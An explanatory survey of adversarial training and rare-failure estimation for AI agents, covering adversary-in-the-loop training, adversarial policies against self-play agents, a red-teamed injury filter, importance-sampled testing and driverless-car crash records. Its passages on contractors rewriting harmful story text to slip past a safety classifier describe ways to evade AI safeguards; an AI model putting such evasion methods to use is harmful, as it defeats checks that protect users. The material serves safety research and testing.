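If oracle queries and computing time were unlimited, any competent learning algorithm could achieve this. Before each episode, a program would run the agent in every possible environment. Whenever it found a catastrophic transcript, it would add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again. The loop would end because the agent learns from each failure, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of failures to learn from. The obstacle is the size of the search. If the environment can respond in ten ways at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰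 sequences of responses to check.

Christiano's practical version replaces the search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment:

- If the transcript is catastrophic, the agent receives −1 and the adversary +1, and the count of games starts again from zero.
- If it is not, the adversary receives −1 and the count goes up by one.
- When the adversary has failed *N* times in a row, the agent goes on to a real episode.

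The hope is that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Christiano wrote that the approach has serious problems and would probably not work on its own. If the adversary failed 3,000 times in a row, the rule of three would put its success rate against this agent below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but that bound would not apply to a different adversary or to the real environment.

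The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter objected that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the oracle evaluates only outcomes, then for any outcome the oracle labels catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of the agent's actions. No policy is then safe, and the search can always find another failure. The commenter suggested either limiting what the environment can do or having the oracle evaluate the agent's decisions as well as the outcomes. Christiano's definition of a catastrophic transcript is already closer to the second option.

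Chance makes that judgment difficult. An adversary that controls the ledge can make the robot slip at any time, so the oracle has to decide whether taking the ledge was catastrophically bad. If it was, the robot must never use the ledge, as under an almost-sure constraint of zero falls. If it was an acceptable risk, the robot will learn nothing about slips from the loop. Neither answer depends on how often slips really happen, because the adversary's choices contain no information about that.

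### Forces on a simulated robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained an adversary together with an agent in five simulated control tasks. The adversary applied forces to chosen points on the agent's body, such as the centre of a pendulum or the feet of a two-legged walker, and its reward was the negative of the agent's. The agent learned for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learned against the fixed agent, and so on. Pinto and colleagues kept retraining the adversary because an agent can overfit to one that never changes.

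The adversary found pushes that a random disturbance would seldom produce at the right moment. When the cart under the pendulum was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could have slowed down.

The researchers trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 with an ordinary method. In the four harder tasks, the average policy trained with the adversary scored higher even when nothing disturbed it. The results for the best single policy were mixed.

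| Task | Ordinary training | Training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Pinto and colleagues then changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground, neither of which the adversary had changed during training. The policies trained with an adversary generally kept more of their reward than those trained without one. This supports the method's premise that an error in the simulator acts on the robot like an extra force. The policies also did better against a newly trained adversary, though it used the same kinds of push as the one they had trained with. All of these tests measured reward, so they do not show how often a robot fell.

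### Opponents that play badly and win

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained for simulated games between two robots. The agents had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The attackers could control only the opposing robot and could not change an agent's program or sensor readings. They trained their robot for 20 million steps.

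In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the normal blocker won 47% of the time and the adversarial one 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary but did worse than before against a normal blocker.

Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not cause these failures. An engineer who tested the runner against random opponents would have found almost nothing wrong with it, and hundreds of millions of steps of self-play had not corrected the weakness.

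Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired runner, and it won at least as often as the first. The new adversary had to trip the runner up, though, which suggests that the repair had removed the original weakness. But a runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to deal with a normal blocker. Even when the runner trained against both opponents, the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

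One response is to train against many adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) draws one at random from a group for each run, so an agent that overfits to one adversary becomes an easier target for the others. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), Czempin and Gleave found in two simple environments that new attackers needed more training to beat agents trained against a varied population, though they could still succeed eventually. Larger populations gave more protection.

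How the adversaries learn also matters. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), agents trained with a single adversary coped fairly well with random noise in their actions, but training with a group protected them better against a learned attack. This worked when only the most damaging adversaries in the group kept learning. When all of them kept learning, the agent performed poorly even against the most damaging one in its training group.

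### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested a version of Christiano's idea, at his suggestion, with people as adversaries. They used a language task rather than reinforcement learning. One program wrote the next sentence of a story, and a second, the filter, had to reject any sentence in which a character came to harm. Letting such a sentence through counted as a catastrophe.

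The team trained the filter on labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds. First, contractors wrote injurious passages that the filter accepted. A language model then paraphrased these passages. In the last round, the contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements. After each round, the team added the successful attacks to the training data.

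| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious passages missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Attackers needed about twice as long to find a failure, and the failures they found were somewhat less blatant. The ordinary test showed no change, though the filter missed three passages after the first round. But that test could not have detected even a large improvement. Two misses in 2,447 injurious passages are compatible with any true rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, and the team had to label more than 100,000 passages to get this result. They would have needed around 20 times as many injurious passages for each version of the filter to show reliably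 that the training had halved a failure rate of 0.1%.

The low miss rate came mainly from the strict threshold. The filter rejected any passage it scored above roughly 0.2%, and so threw away a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers noticed no loss of quality because the first program could write another sentence, but a car in fast traffic doesn't have that option.

According to the team's retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), the original, more ambitious aim was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious sentence.

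### Learning both sides of a game

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, prove a guarantee, which the experiments above do not provide. It covers games in which two players move at the same time and chance also affects what happens next. The players' goals may differ without being opposed. The learner does not know the transition probabilities and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

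The learner keeps a range of plausible probabilities for every state and pair of actions. It steers the game towards the combinations it has tried least, and plans for the worst probabilities in its ranges so that it can be confident of getting there. Once the ranges are narrow enough, it either returns an approximate equilibrium or proves that no exact one exists. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of runs it needs is at most

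*R*²*H*⁴|*S*|²|*A*| / (*p*ε²)

where *R* is the largest reward, *H* the number of steps in a run, |*S*| the number of states, |*A*| the number of joint actions and ε the permitted error. The remaining factor, *p*, is a lower bound on the chance of reaching even the least accessible combination when both players try to get there. If only a gust that comes once in 10,000 runs leads to some state, *p* is at most 0.0001, and the bound is at least 1,000 times larger than it would be for *p* = 0.1.

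In tests on six small games, one hard-to-reach combination could delay the rest of the learning. In a game where the players must cooperate three times in a row, the learner's strategy earned nothing for about the first third of training. The learner found full cooperation only near the end, after sampling the most difficult combination often enough. Even so, it needed only 43 million runs, compared with 730 million for a learner that explored at random.

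Two of the assumptions limit how far this applies to safety. A single learner controls both players while it explores, so the opponent helps it visit every situation. This solves the problem of the predictable training partner, but a real opponent would not cooperate. The learner must also know in advance which transitions are possible. He and Parker acknowledge that this excludes "rare or unseen transitions", which may occur in practice when data are sparse. Their program also gives every listed transition a probability of at least 1 in 100,000, so it would overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million slip at least tenfold.

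### How much power to give the adversary

Worst-case training can make an agent too cautious. If the adversary can cause a fall on every trip, the delivery robot will always learn to take the long route. If the adversary is limited to causing a fall on fewer than one trip in 500, the short route remains the better choice, as in the earlier robust comparison. The route the robot learns therefore depends on the limit the designer sets for the adversary.

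Most experiments limit the size of a disturbance rather than its frequency. Pinto and colleagues compare their limit on force to the level in CVaR, because a stronger adversary makes the agent concentrate on worse cases. They warn that very strong forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), the adversary leads a robot into unexplored dangerous situations, and one parameter caps the disturbance. *LiRA* (2024) uses an adversary to expose the agent to rare events, and keeps the disturbances within fixed bounds around zero to avoid distorting the original environment too much. But a designer cannot infer from a cap on force how often such a push would occur outside the simulator.

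A known problem with the method of Pinto and colleagues is that the adversary can learn faster than the agent and destabilise training with overly aggressive disturbances. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses this by scoring the adversary on the total cost to the agent divided by the total squared size of the disturbances. A small, well-timed push can then score higher than a large one. For example, a push of size 1 that adds 10 points to the cost scores 10, while a push of size 3 that adds 45 points scores only 5.

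Limits of this kind also help rule out implausible attacks. Pinto and colleagues point out that an adversary in a simulator can have "super-powers", such as the ability to suddenly change the friction of the floor. An agent that prepares for events that cannot happen may give up performance without any benefit. Gleave and colleagues avoided this by letting the attacker act only through its own robot's body, and Christiano avoided it by having the oracle ignore implausible situations.

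An adversary that is too weak is a harder problem, because its failure looks the same as the agent's success. The story filter showed this on a small scale. The contractors tended to find borderline cases, especially against the later versions, but members of the research team found more blatant failures with the same tool because they knew different tricks. If only the contractors had tested the filter, it would have seemed safer than it was.

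Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that current defences are expensive and make models less accurate, and that other design choices may remove the risk without those defences. For the robot on the ledge, one such choice could be a railing, which would protect it from slips as well as pushes.

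## Measuring failure rates in tests and on the road

An operator deciding whether to deploy a finished agent needs to know how often it will fail. The simplest test is to run the agent many times under ordinary conditions and count the failures. When failures are rare, this takes a very large number of runs, as the 3/*n* rule shows.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, describe a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not deploy a car that has more than one accident per 100 million miles. To check the accident rate, it would have to test-drive the car for at least that distance, and for about 300 million miles to reach 95% confidence.

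### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues concentrate testing on situations where the agent is likely to fail. The tester chooses the starting condition of each run, such as the shape of a race track, but cannot control chance events after that. A neural network predicts the probability *f*(*x*) that the agent will fail from starting condition *x*. A prediction takes almost no time compared with a run, so the tester can screen many starting conditions and run the agent only from those with the highest predicted probability of failure.

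The network learns from examples of failures, but a good agent rarely fails. One of the two test tasks was to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls from it would have taken longer than training it. The researchers instead used failures recorded during training, when earlier versions of the agent fell much more often. The network also receives the stage of training and, where relevant, the amount of random exploration, so it can adjust its predictions for the finished agent.

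The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the failure probability is a product:

*f*(*x*, θ) = *g*(*x*) · *h*(θ)

Here *g* measures the difficulty of the starting condition, and *h* measures the agent's tendency to fail at version θ. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the network gets 1,000 times as many examples of failure to learn *g* from. The network may estimate *h* badly for the final version, but this doesn't matter because *h* multiplies every prediction equally and the method uses only their relative sizes.

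To search for a failure, the tester draws a batch of starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk of failure, and repeats with new batches until the agent fails. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents, with the range in brackets. In the driving task, a failure was a collision with a wall.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
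|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the median humanoid agent, random testing would take about 77 hours to find a fall. Guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network that guides it. A tester who ran 300,000 random episodes, as many as the agent had trained on, would have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

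The researchers also tried restarting the humanoid from every starting condition that had led to a fall in training. This usually found failures faster than random testing, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell from others. The failure predictor could also miss failures if training removes the common kinds and leaves only unfamiliar ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

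### Keeping the estimate unbiased

A failure found by guided search does not show how often the agent fails in normal use. To estimate that rate, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling:

1. Draw a starting condition *x* from the ordinary distribution.
2. Accept it with probability √*f*(*x*), and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent. If it fails, count the failure as 1/√*f*(*x*).
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, then multiply by the average of √*f* over ordinary starting conditions.

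Suppose the delivery robot begins 1% of its trips on a wet ledge, where it falls once in 100 trips, and the rest on a dry ledge, where it falls once in a million. Its overall risk is about 1 in 9,900. Weighting each ledge's share of trips by the square root of its fall probability, 0.1 for the wet ledge and 0.001 for the dry one, puts about half of the test trips on the wet ledge. After both corrections, a fall on the wet ledge counts as about 0.02 of a fall and one on the dry ledge as about 2 falls. The estimate is correct on average and needs about a twenty-fifth as many trips as random testing for the same variance.

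The square root is the best choice because the starting condition does not fully determine the outcome. If the tester drew starting conditions in proportion to *f* itself, 99% of the trips would be on the wet ledge. A single fall on the dry ledge would then count as about 101 falls, and the variance would be no lower than with random testing.

A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as *f* is above zero wherever the agent can fail. But if the predictor badly underestimates one kind of danger, a tester who does only a few runs will usually miss that danger and report too low a failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the number of tests, and using the random estimate if the random ones produce several failures.

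Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 750 guided episodes in the driving task, compared with 11,000 random ones. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 guided episodes, compared with 510,000 random ones. These reductions, by factors of 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every important way of failing.

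The estimates can also help a designer choose among agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never fallen, so the designer had no basis for choosing among them. Guided testing picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would pick on average.

### Guiding chance events during a run

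Choosing the starting condition does not help if every run starts in the same place. The delivery robot on a uniformly dry ledge falls because of a slip along the way, and the failure predictor would give the same number for every trip. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by treating nature as an agent that chooses the chance events at every step. The trained agent stays fixed while nature learns to choose events that make it fail.

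The method keeps an estimate *v*(*s*) of the probability that the agent will eventually fail from state *s*. After each simulated step it updates the estimate:

*v*(*s*) ← (1 − α)*v*(*s*) + α*w*(*r* + *v*(*s*′))

Here α is the learning rate, *w* is the importance weight of the chance event, and *r* is 1 if the new state *s*′ is a failure and 0 otherwise. Nature's new probability for the event is proportional to

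true probability · (*r* + *v*(*s*′))/*v*(*s*)

On the ledge, *v* is about 0.001 at the start, so the simulated chance of slipping on the first step rises from 0.0001 to 0.0001/0.001 = 10%. The chance is about 1/9 with nine steps left, 1/8 with eight left, and 1 on the last step. Every simulated trip ends in a fall, each step is equally likely to cause it, and the weights on any trip multiply to about 0.001, the true risk. In this ideal case one trip would be enough to measure the risk, but the tester would already have to know *v*. The algorithm therefore improves *v* and nature's choices together. Xu and colleagues prove that both converge to the ideal when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

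In a small grid task with a failure probability of about 0.004, the method's estimate settled after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for random testing. A version for continuous states was tested on a car turning left across the path of another vehicle, where the crash probability was 1.7 in a million. Its estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes, by which time 75% of the simulated runs ended in a crash. Random testing would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

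Over five runs, the estimates averaged about 2.8 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so a single estimate still gave only a rough idea of the size of the risk. Random testing saw no crashes in the same number of episodes, so it estimated the risk as zero. Zero was the better estimate by the usual measure, root-mean-square error, because it can never be wrong by more than the true rate. But an operator who relied on it would conclude that the car was perfectly safe.

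Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, also train a tester to choose which chance events to simulate. Their algorithms start by counting the worst runs in each batch as failures, whether or not the agent failed, and tighten the definition as the simulated conditions get harder. One algorithm trains the tester on whole runs, while the other uses an estimate of the failure probability after each event, as Xu and colleagues' method does.

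The test used a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes and fails about twice in 100,000 runs. Each method had 50,000 runs to estimate this failure rate. Random testing produces about one failure in that many runs, and its estimates were off by about 100% on average. The algorithm that learns from whole runs was the most accurate, with an average error of 10% to 11% in its best versions.

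However, the pendulum can fall to either side. When this algorithm learned a single pattern of continuously varying pushes, it tended to find only the falls to one side, and its estimates averaged 51% too low. With two patterns, each could cover one side, and the average error was 10%. This remedy is not available for a kind of failure that none of the patterns produces. In early trials, both algorithms also failed when there were many chance variables to control, as there would be in heavy traffic.

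### Estimating failures without finding them

Guided testing can only count failures that it produces. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, wants to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to find even by searching. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a network behaves catastrophically only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is independently active on one input in 100, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Testing would almost certainly never encounter this case, but someone who understood the network could calculate its probability.

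*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with importance sampling on three small language models. The rare event was a model ranking one particular word or word fragment as the most likely continuation of a random text. Wu and Hilton selected events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of text, then limited each estimation method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

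Their main alternative to importance sampling splits each internal state of the network into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different runs. A comparable method for the delivery robot would record the wind and the wetness of the floor on 1,000 trips, then consider all million possible pairs. If the robot falls only when a rare gust coincides with a rare puddle, this method can detect the risk even if the two never coincided on a recorded trip. But if storms bring both wind and rain, treating them as independent gives the wrong answer.

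Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the recombination method and then random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that do not search for failures, because some failures are practically impossible to find. Their example is a network that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

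In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. A tester in a real project would not have those probabilities. Their own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million risk could be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At every stage, the method discards the cases furthest from failure, copies the rest, and varies the copies.

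When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error would be worse.

The Alignment Research Center's later paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that outperformed random sampling without running the network. It calculates from a network's weights how the outputs are distributed. With about as much computation as *N* random samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N* to within 30%. The networks in this experiment were untrained, with random weights, so the method cannot yet assess a trained agent.

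### Making rare failures forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, also want to avoid causing failures during evaluation, since severe failures may be dangerous even in tests. They build on a 2025 forecasting method by Jones and colleagues, which gives each test task a higher risk score the closer the agent comes to failure. The method plots the logarithm of the share of tasks above each score, fits a straight line to the highest scores, and extends it. If one task in 100 scores above 4 and one in 1,000 scores above 6, the line predicts that one in a million will score above 12.

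Schwarzer and Niekum identify three main sources of error:

- **Noise.** The highest scores in a small test set vary by chance, and no training of the agent can remove this variation.
- **Curvature.** The true scores may rise faster or more slowly than the line.
- **Missing cases.** Deployment may include a rare, dangerous kind of task that does not appear in the test set.

On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they evaluated. They therefore propose training the agent so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large set that simulates deployment, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the simulated deployment, and adjust the agent to reduce the forecast's error.

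An agent could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one language-model experiment without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower the relevant task's risk score.

The reinforcement learning test used grid layouts that an agent had to cross without entering a trap. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually included no such layouts, while a deployment set of 1,920 had about three. The table shows the improvement over the original agent. The worst regret is the highest regret on any deployment layout.

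| | Forecast training | Ordinary training for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Squared forecast error divided by | 14 | 15 |
| The same, after a correction fitted on the training layouts | 52 | 26 |
| Worst regret divided by | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Increase in average reward | 27% | 18% |

Before the correction, ordinary training improved the forecast just as much as the special training did, so the special training gave better forecasts only when combined with the correction. The special training had a much clearer advantage in the password experiment, where it reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for direct risk reduction or for correcting the forecast alone.

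Moves in the grid were deterministic, so the experiment tested rare layouts but not rare accidents in ordinary layouts. The method also needs a score that rises before anything goes wrong. For the delivery robot, the score might measure how close it comes to the edge, but if slips occur without warning, 1,000 trips without a slip provide no near misses to extrapolate from. The method also needs a large set of training tasks that already includes the rare kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their agents only on new tasks of the kinds used in training.

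### Testing a real car in simulated traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues applied guided testing to a physical vehicle. The reinforcement learner controls the surrounding traffic and learns when another car should brake or cut in to expose weaknesses in the automated driver. Importance weights correct the resulting crash rate.

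An ordinary learner would make little progress on this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues remove the uncritical moments from the training data and connect the critical ones, so the learner studies only situations that could lead to a crash. They call this dense learning and report that it made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving tests. At a speed-up of 10,000, the car company's 300 million test miles would shrink to 30,000.

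In the physical experiments, an automated car drove on highway and urban test tracks while an augmented-reality system added simulated vehicles to what it perceived. The car could therefore collide with these vehicles without damage. The estimated crash rate still depends on how often real drivers make each manoeuvre, which the researchers modelled from recorded traffic.

### Crash records of driverless fleets

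Operating records include hazards that no designer thought of, which is their main advantage over simulations. The largest published record comes from Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis. Waymo's driving software is not known to be a reinforcement learner, so its record is not evidence that reinforcement learning is safe, but it does show how precisely anyone can measure rare failures in practice.

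The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in an outside comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Companies must report even minor contacts that a human driver would never report to the police, so the researchers had to judge which crashes were comparable. Carrier Management (2026) reports that they classed 22% of 736 crashes, from several companies, as serious enough for a police report. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

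At the human rate, those miles would have produced about 200 crashes. Waymo's count was 64, with a plausible range of about 49 to 82 after allowing for chance, or 59% to 75% fewer crashes than at the human rate. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 136 Waymo crashes, so doubtful classifications are unlikely to explain all of it.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and adds Atlanta to the four cities. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. The IIHS study found a reduction of 81%, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%.

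### What the mileage shows about fatal crashes

The 3/*n* rule gives the strongest conclusion about fatal crashes that a fleet's mileage could support, because it assumes there were none. Waymo, for example, lists a total of 271.3 million driverless miles.

| Miles without a fatal crash | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 6 |
| 271.3 million | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.3 |
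| 5 billion | 0.06 |

The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles. Even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would only just show that the fleet was no worse than this average. One fatal crash in that distance would raise the upper bound on the fatal crash rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and two would raise it to about 2.3. Showing a 95% reduction, to match the figure for serious crashes, would take around five billion miles without a fatal crash.

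The comparison with the national average is also rough. A fatal crash can involve several vehicles and kill several people, so deaths per mile differ from the rate at which a car is involved in a fatal crash. The national average includes rural roads and highways, while robotaxis drive mostly in cities. Analysts must also decide whether to count a crash in which a speeding driver hits a driverless car stopped at a light.

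The large reductions in injury crashes make a low rate of fatal crashes more plausible, but this is an extrapolation, like a forecast from the highest risk scores. The extrapolation works if fatal crashes are more severe versions of the same events. It could miss a separate kind of failure, such as not recognising an unusual obstacle at high speed.

### Changes in software, routes and weather

Adding up a fleet's miles treats them as repeated trials of one driver, but the driver changes when a company updates its software. If the current version has driven only 27 million of those miles without a fatal crash, its record is still consistent with a rate of up to 11 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Earlier versions' records are relevant if an update changes little, but an update can also introduce a new fault. Every car with that software can then make the same mistake, so their failures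 are not independent.

Results also vary by city. Axios reports reductions in crashes ranging from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', though the researchers cautioned that the sample was small. An average over these cities does not predict the rate in a new one with different streets and driving habits.

Snow is uncommon in all five cities in Waymo's comparison, so the record provides little evidence about driving on icy roads. The same is true of any condition that makes up a small share of the miles. If 1% of the 271.3 million miles were in heavy rain, that would be about 2.7 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate in heavy rain would be about 110 per 100 million miles.
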